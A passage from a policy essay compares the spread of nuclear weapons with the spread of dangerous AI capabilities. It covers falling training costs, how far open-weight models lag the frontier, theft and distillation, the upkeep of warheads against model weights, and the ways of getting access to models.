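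The Central Intelligence Agency's forecast after India's 1974 test was no better. The agency had expected only one country to build nuclear weapons between 1966 and 1976, and now it listed ten that might. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have done so since the test. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had so far resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Forecasters usually assumed the same, but Healey was generalising from very few cases. Robichaud thinks, much as Kemp does, that the number of nuclear-armed states stopped at nine because the vast majority of governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb, and almost all of them kept to that decision. Scarce material therefore explains only part of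 why nuclear weapons spread so slowly. Some governments held back because an ally with the bomb had promised to defend them, which is one of Horowitz's alternatives to adoption. Others feared sanctions or an air strike.

Robichaud draws the encouraging lesson for AI that what is possible is not inevitable. The failed forecasts are a reason to distrust predictions that people will do something just because they could. But restraint worked in the nuclear case because fewer than two hundred governments had to exercise it, and each government that built the weapons added only itself to the list of nuclear states. A developer that publishes the weights of a capable model gives its abilities to everyone who can run it, no matter how many other developers hold back. People also have much less reason to decline an AI model than a government has to decline a nuclear weapon. They mostly want models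 for writing software and answering questions, and the dangerous abilities come with the useful ones.

### Dearer at the frontier, cheaper behind it

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government's concerns determine whether the rising cost of the frontier or the falling cost of a fixed capability matters more. A government that wants to know how close companies are to some new ability should watch the frontier, while one that fears a model able to help a novice hack the power grid has to watch the cost of that fixed capability.

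The computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to an estimate cited in Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025). Spending has also grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals cover the whole company, including any spending on running models for customers, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of training one model.

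Behind the frontier, costs are falling. Training a program to classify images from a standard collection, ImageNet, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a two-hundredfold fall in four years, whereas McNamara had worried that a bomb might become two to five times cheaper. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing power in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

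Costs fall because chips provide more computation for the money and better algorithms need less computation. Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance, which helps the developers who are already ahead. Pilz and colleagues took both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to models that learn from less data.

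Pilz and colleagues imagine a leading AI company, a mid-sized firm and a small research group, each spending a steady amount on training. At first none of them can train a model with some dangerous capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the leading company gets X first because it has the most to spend, followed by the mid-sized firm and eventually the research group. By then the leading company has newer capabilities that the others can't afford. A leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely while X spreads to everyone, so the fact that the best closed models are still ahead is little reassurance about misuse.

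The example leaves out that the leaders have increased their spending, which widens their lead, and that they keep some improvements to themselves, which delays everyone else. Some dangerous abilities may never need a large budget. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons. More importantly, the example assumes that each developer has only the models it trains itself, but real developers can publish their weights for others to use.

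The leaders' advantage would shrink if extra computing power stopped improving models much. A research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) predicts that this will happen and that "meek" models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones. The newsletter Interconnects expects other models to keep chasing the leaders for now, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Either way, an ability that exists today gets cheaper. The dispute matters more for defence, because defenders want a better model than attackers have, and no such model exists if all models are about equally good.

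### A worked example

A simple formula gives a sense of the timescale. If a capability costs C0 to train at first, and the cost falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years it costs:

C(t) = C0 / r^t

Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train. The cost would have to fall ten-thousandfold before someone with $10,000 could train another. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, that takes log(10,000) / log(r) years. At illustrative rates, this is about 8.4 years if costs fall threefold a year and 4 years if they fall tenfold.

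| Years after the first model | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $10,000 |
| 6 | $137,000 | $100 |
| 8 | $15,000 | $1 |

Measured training costs have fallen by closer to a factor of three a year. The cost of training the image classifier fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year and, if Mosaic's claim is right, the cost of matching GPT-3 fell by about 3.2. Pilz and colleagues cite findings that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, and that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halves every nine months. These are yearly factors of 1.4 and 2.5, which together reduce the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At these rates, the person with $10,000 waits about seven or eight years.

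The price of using a model has fallen at a similar pace or faster. Epoch AI found that the price per token (a fragment of text) for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least threefold a year.

The starting cost affects the wait less than one might expect. If the first model cost $1 billion, the wait would be about two years longer at the threefold rate and one year longer at the tenfold rate. The rate matters much more, and it is less certain. Most measurements of training cost come from image recognition and from models that are now old, and none concerns a dangerous ability. The formula is also unreliable over long periods, as the one-dollar model in the table suggests. Chips and algorithms will presumably reach limits, and training a large model will still require skilled people.

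The calculation also applies only to people who train their own model. People who download a model's weights pay nothing for its training and only have to wait until a developer publishes them.

### How long the wait has been

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that wait using scores from an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's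 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap in Raschka's figures does not close steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. He adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case capabilities take longer to become freely available than he measured.

Others have used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones. The British government's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a piece for Epoch AI.

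| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
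| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen. The hacking figures are more useful for judging misuse than any general score. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it did as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

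AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the leap in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April 2026. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Five months after Anthropic announced it, the company's own researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that Zhipu's next release, the open-weight model GLM-5.3, could do this too. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But Barry also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking, with a lag that fits Anthropic's account reasonably well.

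Western intelligence agencies seem to have expected this. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, understood the agencies to believe that nobody could restrict these abilities to well-meaning users any longer. The evidence on biology is thinner, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind in biology too.

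A dangerous ability doesn't have to spread as fast as general ability. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured how well its model could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. If the reduction worked and nobody trains the skill back in, Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap in general ability to two months without doing the same for this kind of hacking. Zhipu's release shows that defenders can't count on every developer to take this precaution.

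Publishing a model's weights also doesn't mean everyone can run it. Kimi K3, from which K3.1 Pro was developed, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming chip, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The recent models in its comparison had around 30 billion parameters or fewer. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. For difficult tasks, it may be safer to use Toner's figure of a couple of years between needing a world-class computing cluster and needing only a gaming chip.

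Open-weight models also tend to be cheap for people who rent the computing power. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, so part of the difference may come from what each company chooses to charge.

### Release, theft, imitation and rediscovery

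No nuclear state has offered its weapons to anyone who wants them, but AI developers regularly publish capable models. They have good reasons. AISI notes that users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not changing without notice, and that some safety research needs access to the weights. But users can also remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can undo a release, whereas South Africa dismantled its six warheads.

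Even if a developer keeps its model's weights private, a thief may copy them. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, whereas stolen uranium is missing from its owner's stock. The thief can also sell any number of copies of the weights, but can sell the uranium only once. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

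Stolen AI model weights could spread the way stolen hacking tools have. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already fixed the Windows flaw that one of the tools exploited, but many users had not installed the fix. That June, Russian military hackers used that tool in an attack called NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Stealing weights from a well-defended AI company is probably beyond most criminal gangs, but a gang could use weights that someone else had stolen and then sold or published.

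A developer can imitate a stronger model without stealing it, by putting a large number of questions to it and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Nuclear weapons have no real counterpart, because a government that watches a rival's test learns that the bomb works but rather little about how to build one. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), an article on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro had restored the standing of Chinese models, the Chinese commentator She Zongming writes that American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all accused Chinese developers of distillation. Moonshot replied that the advances in Kimi K3 came from its own changes to the model's design.

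She thinks K3.1 Pro settles the matter in Moonshot's favour, because it improved on K3 after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against copying. That shows at most that Chinese developers don't depend entirely on fresh copying. Answers collected earlier would still be useful, and some copying may have got past the defences. Nobody outside these companies can easily tell how much of the progress came from imitation. If much of it did, keeping weights private protects a capability less than it seems to, since anyone who can question a hosted model can learn something from it.

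Developers can also work things out for themselves, as the Soviet Union had to do for much of its bomb even though it had Fuchs's description. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, but Epoch AI reports that the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. More developers will be able to do this as costs fall. GPT-4, in 2023, was probably the first model to use more than 10^25 operations in training. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have used more than 10^26 by 2030.

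The release of model weights has been the most important route for non-state actors, and it is why they have waited months for new capabilities. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow and guarded them perfectly, a small group might have to wait seven or eight years for a capability that cost $100 million, as in the worked example, though imitation would shorten that. AI has spread fast in the last few years, but the speed depends a good deal on what a small number of companies decide to publish. Even if they all stopped, a dangerous capability would keep getting cheaper.

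### A bomb that needs ever less uranium

Toner explains why this differs from the nuclear case by imagining that nuclear technology kept improving, so that a small weapon needed less and less uranium and less enrichment. At first governments could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anybody with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Their controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI behaves like this imaginary technology, and that we are lucky real nuclear technology has not.

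Nuclear weapons have become slightly easier to build, if Kemp is right that most states could now build centrifuges. But a chain reaction requires a minimum amount of fissile material, so no improvement in design will let anyone make a bomb from ordinary materials.

Toner's thought experiment understates how easily AI can spread in one way. Everyone in that imaginary world still has to make a bomb, but with open weights, one developer trains the model and everyone else copies it. A closer parallel would be a bomb that its owner could duplicate for free and send to strangers.

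The comparison is also too harsh. In that world a finished weapon becomes easy to get, whereas AI makes it easy to get help with a dangerous task that somebody still has to carry out. The parallel is closest for hacking, where a model may do most of the work itself, and much looser for a biological weapon, which somebody has to make in a laboratory.

A newer AI model might sometimes protect people from an older one, whereas a better nuclear bomb doesn't protect anyone from older bombs. Toner accepts that defenders with a frontier model could stop some attacks by people using weaker models. She wants governments to prepare during the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Software companies can use the best models to find and repair flaws before attackers can download anything as good, and on the current figures for hacking they have roughly half a year to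 do it. Defending against biological attacks may be harder. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

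## What it takes to keep a nuclear weapon or an AI model usable

The argument's third premise is that nuclear weapons are expensive to keep and AI models are not. This is true, since the United States spends tens of billions of dollars a year on its nuclear forces, while anyone can leave a downloaded model on a hard drive for years and pay nothing. But the premise supports the argument only if the cost of upkeep limits how many people could use a nuclear weapon. A government that has built its own bomb has usually gained the means to maintain it in the process. Upkeep should be a bigger obstacle for someone who got a weapon without building it, and two episodes from the end of the Soviet Union help test this. Ukraine inherited thousands of Soviet warheads, and a Russian general claimed that dozens of portable bombs had gone missing.

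### Parts that decay

Many modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the force of the explosion. Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, meaning that half of any supply decays in that time. After t years, the fraction left is:

fraction left = (1/2)^(t / 12.3)

The tritium in a warhead decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so 57 per cent remains after ten years and 32 per cent after twenty. The owner has to keep replacing it, and since tritium hardly occurs in nature, a country normally needs a reactor to make more. How soon the loss impairs the warhead depends on how much margin its designers allowed. The bombs of 1945 used no tritium, but they had other short-lived parts.

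Plutonium lasts far longer, because the isotope that weapons mainly use has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and only about 0.14 per cent of it decays in half a century. The worry is that even this slow decay gradually damages the metal from within. The United States wants to be able to make 80 new plutonium cores, or pits, a year as close to 2030 as possible, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* lists the cost and strategy of pit production among the issues members of Congress have raised with the agency.

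### What the United States pays

The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) that American plans for nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over those ten years, or about $95 billion a year. Its previous estimate, for 2023 to 2032, was $756 billion. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, breaks down the $946 billion in *The USA’s Nuclear Weapons Will Cost Nearly $1 Trillion*.

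| Purpose | Cost, 2025–2034 ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Operating and sustaining the forces | 357 | 38% |
| Modernising delivery systems and the weapons they carry | 309 | 33% |
| Possible costs beyond the budgeted amounts | 129 | 14% |
| Modernising command, communications and early warning | 79 | 8% |
| Modernising the weapons laboratories' facilities | 72 | 8% |

Jonathan Landay of Reuters reported that the total leaves out an 81 per cent cost overrun on Sentinel, the next American land-based missile.

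The first row, about $36 billion a year, covers upkeep in the narrow sense. Most of the rest pays for replacements, which are also part of upkeep over several decades because missiles and submarines wear out. The Department of Energy has a separate budget for the warheads and the laboratories and factories behind them. That budget received $20.4 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, plus $3.9 billion from separate tax legislation, and the department has asked for $27.4 billion for 2027.

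These figures are a poor guide to the minimum cost of a nuclear arsenal. The United States wants weapons on land, at sea and in the air that will work on any day for decades, because it hopes to deter other states by being able to retaliate. North Korea maintains a nuclear arsenal for a tiny fraction of the money. A terrorist group that meant to explode a single bomb would not need early-warning satellites or new submarines, so most of the American costs would not apply to it.

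### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Skilled staff also need replacing, as the United States learned when it began refurbishing the W76, a warhead for the Trident missiles on American and British submarines. The work required a secret material code-named Fogbank, which the country had last made in the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for warheads, needed more, it no longer knew how to make it. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes the government's auditors, who found that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left.

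GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2009 that the first refurbished warhead had been delayed from September 2007 to September 2008 and that the agency had spent $69 million on the problem. In a reply on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said that anyone starting to produce such a complex material should expect trouble. It said that it had since solved the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

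Bad management and lost expertise are compatible explanations of the case, because the agency lost expertise by letting its last experts retire without writing down what they knew. A newspaper had cited the case as a sign that American expertise was eroding. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the auditors had found bad management instead, and the auditors did find that the agency had drawn up a plan for this risk but failed to carry it out.

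Fogbank supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that a country can lose the ability to make a weapon if it stops practising. It also shows that a rich nuclear state can recover a lost skill quickly. The delay was about a year, and $69 million is about a third of one per cent of the current annual warhead budget. A holder with no laboratories or factories would have found recovery much harder.

### Guards and locks

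An owner has to guard a warhead for as long as it exists, and Russia struggled to pay for this in the 1990s. CNS's *Suitcase Nukes* (2002), a study from an American research centre on nonproliferation, describes officers at nuclear storage sites who took second jobs because their pay was low. In the mid-1990s, nearly 3,500 retired officers still lived inside the closed compounds. At one site, a retired officer got local criminals into the most secure zone, where they stole small arms intended for the guards. By 2002, only 47 per cent of the storage sites had received the new fences and other equipment the United States was paying for.

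A holder that neglects this part of the upkeep is still a nuclear power, but it makes theft easier and so gives others an easier way to acquire a weapon. The expense of upkeep could therefore increase the number of holders, contrary to the premise.

Many warheads also have a permissive action link, a coded lock meant to prevent anyone from setting off the weapon without authority. Accounts of Soviet locks differ. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, dismissed those on the air-launched cruise missiles in Ukraine as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". Sokov (2004), in *Suitcase Nukes*, relays a Russian press report that the Soviet Union's portable weapons would disable themselves if anyone tried to force the lock. These were different weapons, so both accounts may be right. Even a lock that only delays use is helpful, because the owner can search for the weapon while its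 parts decay.

### The warheads that Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory: 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with their own cruise missiles, and nearly 2,900 shorter-range weapons. The shorter-range weapons had all gone to Russia by mid-1992. In *Interpreting the Bomb*, Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017) used archives and interviews to examine what Ukraine could have done with the rest.

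Authority to launch the missiles remained in Moscow. Estimates at the time were that Ukraine would need 6 to 18 months to establish its own launch control, which was plausible because Ukrainian factories had made 46 of the missiles and a good deal of the Soviet Union's guidance and command equipment. Blair thought assembling a force from what Ukraine had or could seize would cost relatively little at first.

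Ukraine had easier access to the bombers' weapons. Dubinin (2018) says in *Ukraine's Nuclear Ambitions* that Ukraine gained control of more than 600 air-force warheads when the units looking after them swore allegiance to it in May 1992. NTI states that Ukraine never had operational control of any of the weapons. Some of this disagreement is about what "control" means, since guarding a warhead is different from being able to detonate it. Dubinin was also Russia's negotiator, and Russia wanted other governments to see Ukraine as a proliferator.

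Maintaining the weapons was harder. Dubinin writes that only specialists from the plants that had made a missile or warhead could maintain it properly, and that all the warheads came from Russia. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, told a Canadian journalist that his country could become "a hostage of its own missiles". The 130 older missiles contained toxic, corrosive fuel and would reach the end of their service life in 1998.

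Ukraine could offer missile maintenance in return, since a Ukrainian factory serviced missiles in Russia. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) describes a proposal by Ukraine's chief missile designer to trade that work for the servicing of warheads. In the talks that Dubinin led, missile experts from both countries quickly drafted an agreement about missiles. The two sides made no progress on warheads, because Ukraine wanted Russia to recognise it as their owner and Russia refused.

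Ukrainian officials also estimated what it would cost to maintain the weapons alone. The foreign ministry expected the warheads to expire in five to ten years, after which reprocessing their fissile material would cost $400–500 million a year. It is unclear whether this estimate included building a warhead factory. The space agency thought $3 billion would pay for a new guidance system for the 46 Ukrainian-made missiles, a centrifuge plant and a warhead factory.

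Together, the estimates imply that Ukraine could have had usable warheads for 3.5 to 9.5 years before it had to make new ones. That assumes the old warheads would have lasted without Russian servicing. CNS believes that all types of Soviet warheads needed frequent maintenance, in which case Ukraine's might have become unreliable much sooner.

Opinions differ on whether Ukraine could have built what it lacked. In a review of a later book by Budjeryn, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that keeping the weapons "was never an option", because Ukraine lacked much of the necessary command and support equipment and couldn't afford it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Ukraine's scientists and factories were a greater asset than the warheads and would have let it take direct control of part of the arsenal. Sinovets and Budjeryn think that Ukraine's science and industry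 could have produced everything it needed, given time and money, and that it started with more than India, Pakistan or North Korea had. But Ukraine was very short of both time and money, and Budjeryn reports that Volodymyr Horbulin, a former national security adviser, later called this the main difficulty.

So the need for upkeep did not make the weapons useless to Ukraine at once, but it set a deadline by which Ukraine would have had to enrich uranium and build warheads itself, as other nuclear states had done. Inheriting an arsenal only postponed the work of making one. Upkeep may not have been decisive in Ukraine's choice to disarm, however. Its leaders also expected sanctions and the loss of Russian fuel for the reactors that supplied about 30 per cent of the country's energy, and few of them had ever wanted a nuclear deterrent.

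### The missing suitcase bombs

In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council, said a commission he had set up could locate only 48 of 132 portable nuclear weapons. The press called them suitcase bombs, although they would have weighed 30 kilograms or more. Lebed later gave several other totals, and Russian officials denied that such weapons had ever existed.

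CNS concluded in 2002 that the weapons had probably existed and probably had not been stolen. According to Sokov, the commission's chairman said two years later that it had finished its work and matched the records to actual weapons, which would mean that none were missing.

But if a terrorist group had obtained some of these bombs in the early 1990s, each would have missed up to 20 component replacements by 2002. The general in charge of storing Russia's warheads said that small weapons needed new components every few months, and other sources said every six months. CNS thought a stolen weapon would almost certainly no longer produce its full explosion by then, and might produce no nuclear explosion at all.

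One suggested cause of the short interval is tritium decay, but only 2.8 per cent of tritium decays in six months, so this can't fully explain it unless the design left almost no margin. Some other component may have failed sooner. The evidence for the short interval is also second-hand, mostly from Russian officials and retired officers who had good reason to reassure people. No outsider has published an examination of one of the weapons.

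Even if they were right, decay would not have made a stolen bomb harmless. As CNS points out, the thieves could still have extracted the plutonium for a cruder nuclear weapon, or for a "dirty bomb" that only scatters radioactive material. They would then be in the position that worries Bunn and Wier, holding stolen material but still needing to build a bomb. Decay would hardly have affected a group that used the weapon within a few months of stealing it, so the lock would have been the only obstacle.

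### Whether upkeep keeps the number of holders down

No state that built its own nuclear weapons is known to have lost them because it couldn't maintain them. South Africa, the only one to give them up, did so by choice. Servicing was a serious obstacle only for the three countries that inherited Soviet weapons. In Belarus, one of the three, the Soviet military installations were a heavy expense for a small country, and Budjeryn finds that Belarusian leaders never contested Russia's command of the missiles there. Upkeep therefore explains, at most, why these three countries have no nuclear weapons today, and politics played a large part in all three cases. About 180 other countries have never had a warhead of their own to maintain, because they couldn't make one or, more often, didn't try.

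The cost of upkeep might discourage some governments from starting a nuclear weapons programme. This effect is hard to measure, because a government that quietly drops the idea leaves little evidence of its reasons. The examples of Pakistan and North Korea suggest that a government with a strong enough motive will find the money.

Acquisition matters even more for non-state actors. No such group is known to have acquired a nuclear warhead. If one did, decay would limit how long the weapon remained dangerous. That would reduce the threat if the group wanted to hide the weapon for years or use it for blackmail, but would help very little if the group wanted to use it immediately. Nuclear weapons are costly to keep, but this cost is a minor reason why so few people could use one.

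### A file that nobody can take back

The weights of an AI model do not decay. A disk that holds them may fail after some years, but the owner can make a second copy and use a routine check to confirm that every number is the same. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model with 30 billion parameters would fit on a memory stick.

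A model also costs its owner nothing when it isn't running. Someone could keep one for five years, then rent chips for the few weeks they want to use it. A warhead in storage needs guards and replacement components even if no one ever uses it.

A release of weights can't be reversed the way the spread of warheads can. Russia and Ukraine could agree to return the warheads left in Ukraine in 1991. For the shorter-range weapons, according to CNS, representatives of both countries authenticated each warhead and checked its serial number against logs in Moscow. The last of Ukraine's warheads left in 1996. This process wouldn't work for model weights. A developer can remove them from its own website, but it has no list of who downloaded them or whom they passed them on to, and a person who handed back one copy could easily have kept another.

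An AI model's safeguards are also weaker than a nuclear weapon's locks. If the report about the Soviet portable weapons is true, a thief who forced the lock would have ruined the bomb. But someone who tries to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model can copy it first and try again if the attempt fails.

### Who pays to run a hosted model

Running a hosted model for millions of people is expensive, but the provider pays for it. The provider buys or rents the chips, covers electricity and repairs, trains new versions and maintains the safeguards. A misuser with an account benefits from all this, including any improvements, without organising any of it. Most of the money comes from other customers and the provider's investors.

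The closest nuclear parallel to misusing a hosted AI model is a plan that Ukraine turned down. General Volodymyr Tolubko wanted to keep the 46 Ukrainian-made missiles as a deterrent and recognised that Ukraine could only afford this by cooperating closely with Russia. According to Budjeryn, the foreign ministry replied that Moscow would insist on a political and military union. Ukraine would have had working weapons but depended on the country it most feared to maintain them. Someone misusing a hosted model similarly depends on its provider, which can watch what users do and cut them off. But the provider has to find the misuser among a vast number of customers, while Russia would have known whose missiles it was servicing.

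The provider spends some of its money on making misuse harder. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output that could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei writes that they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. This is the company's own figure, and it excludes other precautions, such as investigating suspicious accounts.

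Amodei worries that competition will push companies to save this money. When he wrote, some companies had no such classifiers, and nothing required the others to keep theirs. A state has its own reasons to guard its warheads, since it wants to keep them and a thief might use one against it. An AI company has less incentive to maintain a safeguard, because if the safeguard lapses, the company still has its model and its customers, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Customers might never notice if the company turned off a classifier, though they would notice at once if it stopped paying for electricity.

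### What a misuser still has to keep up

Misusers of AI models do have some upkeep. Anyone who runs a large open-weight model on their own equipment needs many specialised chips and the skill to make them work together, and has to deal with broken chips and changing software. This is a real burden for a lone attacker, but only while the model is in use. It gets lighter as chips become cheaper and smaller models reach the same capability, whereas a warhead becomes harder to maintain as it ages.

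People who use a hosted model avoid this work but have to keep their access, and the provider can close an account or withdraw an old model without the user's consent. Losing access matters most for long projects. Amodei thinks a model would probably have to guide an unskilled person for weeks or months to help them make a biological weapon, and the person would have to avoid detection throughout or start again elsewhere.

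Old models can also lose value even though the file stays the same. Defenders with newer models may have already found and fixed the flaws in widely used software that an old model could find last year. The old model then becomes less useful to a hacker as people install the updates, but many are slow to do so, as they were before the NotPetya attack. Some industrial and medical equipment runs the same software for decades.

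Other targets change much less. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent letter will keep fooling some people, and human bodies can't be patched like software. The nearest equivalents to a patch are vaccines, air purification and earlier detection of outbreaks. Amodei wants more investment in all of them but expects only limited protection, because he thinks attackers have the advantage in biology. Unless those defences improve a good deal, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon today would still be dangerous in ten years, even if its owner spent nothing on maintaining it.

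## Who can use a capable AI model

The argument's fourth premise is that very many people can use AI, which is obviously true if any chatbot counts as AI. But the argument's conclusion is about large-scale harm, so these people must be able to use a model capable enough to be dangerous, including the abilities that make it dangerous. A chemistry student with a free account and a security company with a special contract both use AI, but the company may get answers that the student can't.

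To use a nuclear weapon or a capable AI model, a person must have the money to pay for it, the skill to operate it, and permission from whoever controls it. A billionaire could afford a warhead, for example, but no government would sell one. For AI, skill here means only being able to run a model and give it a task. Carrying out an attack may take much more.

### Dynamite and the atomic bomb

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and military technology, distinguishes between open and closed technologies in *Power to the People* (2020). Governments and the organisations that work for them keep a closed technology to themselves, as they have with nuclear weapons. The public can buy, use and adapt an open technology. Her example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867. Miners and railway builders bought it in large quantities, and within about fifteen years Irish nationalists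 were setting it off in British cities. Cronin thinks terrorists rarely want the most advanced weapon and prefer something cheap, simple and easy to hide that is already on sale for another purpose.

Governments can partly restrict a technology that was once freely available. The British parliament passed a strict law on explosives in 1883 in response to bombings, and buyers in most countries now need a licence to buy explosives. A government that controls the factories will eventually control the supply, because each stick of dynamite can be used only once. An AI model is harder to restrict after people have downloaded it, because they can run it as often as they like.

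A hosted AI model doesn't fit well into either of Cronin's types, open or closed technology. Very few companies can afford to make a frontier model, as with a closed technology, but those companies want as many customers as possible. They keep the model on their own servers and let people anywhere in the world send it requests, so they can check each request and refuse harmful ones.

### Five ways to use a model

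How much money, skill and permission a user needs depends on where the model runs and who holds the weights. The costs below for open-weight models are estimates, explained later.

| Way of using a model | Cost | Skill to run it | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | Not for sale | Varies | The developer chooses each user |
| Model for approved users (Claude Mythos 5.2) | $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written | Some programming | The developer vets applicants |
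| Public hosted model (Claude Fable 5.2) | The same; many weaker models are free | Typing a request | Open to most people, with safeguards |
| Large open-weight model on rented chips (Kimi K3) | About $50–70 an hour | Managing servers | None for the weights; an account with the rental company |
| Small open-weight model at home | Up to $2,500 for a chip, plus electricity | Installing a program | None |

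Money cannot buy access to an unreleased model, and even the developer's own staff may have to wait for it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. A few outside evaluators, from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, now work inside the company with "employee-like access".

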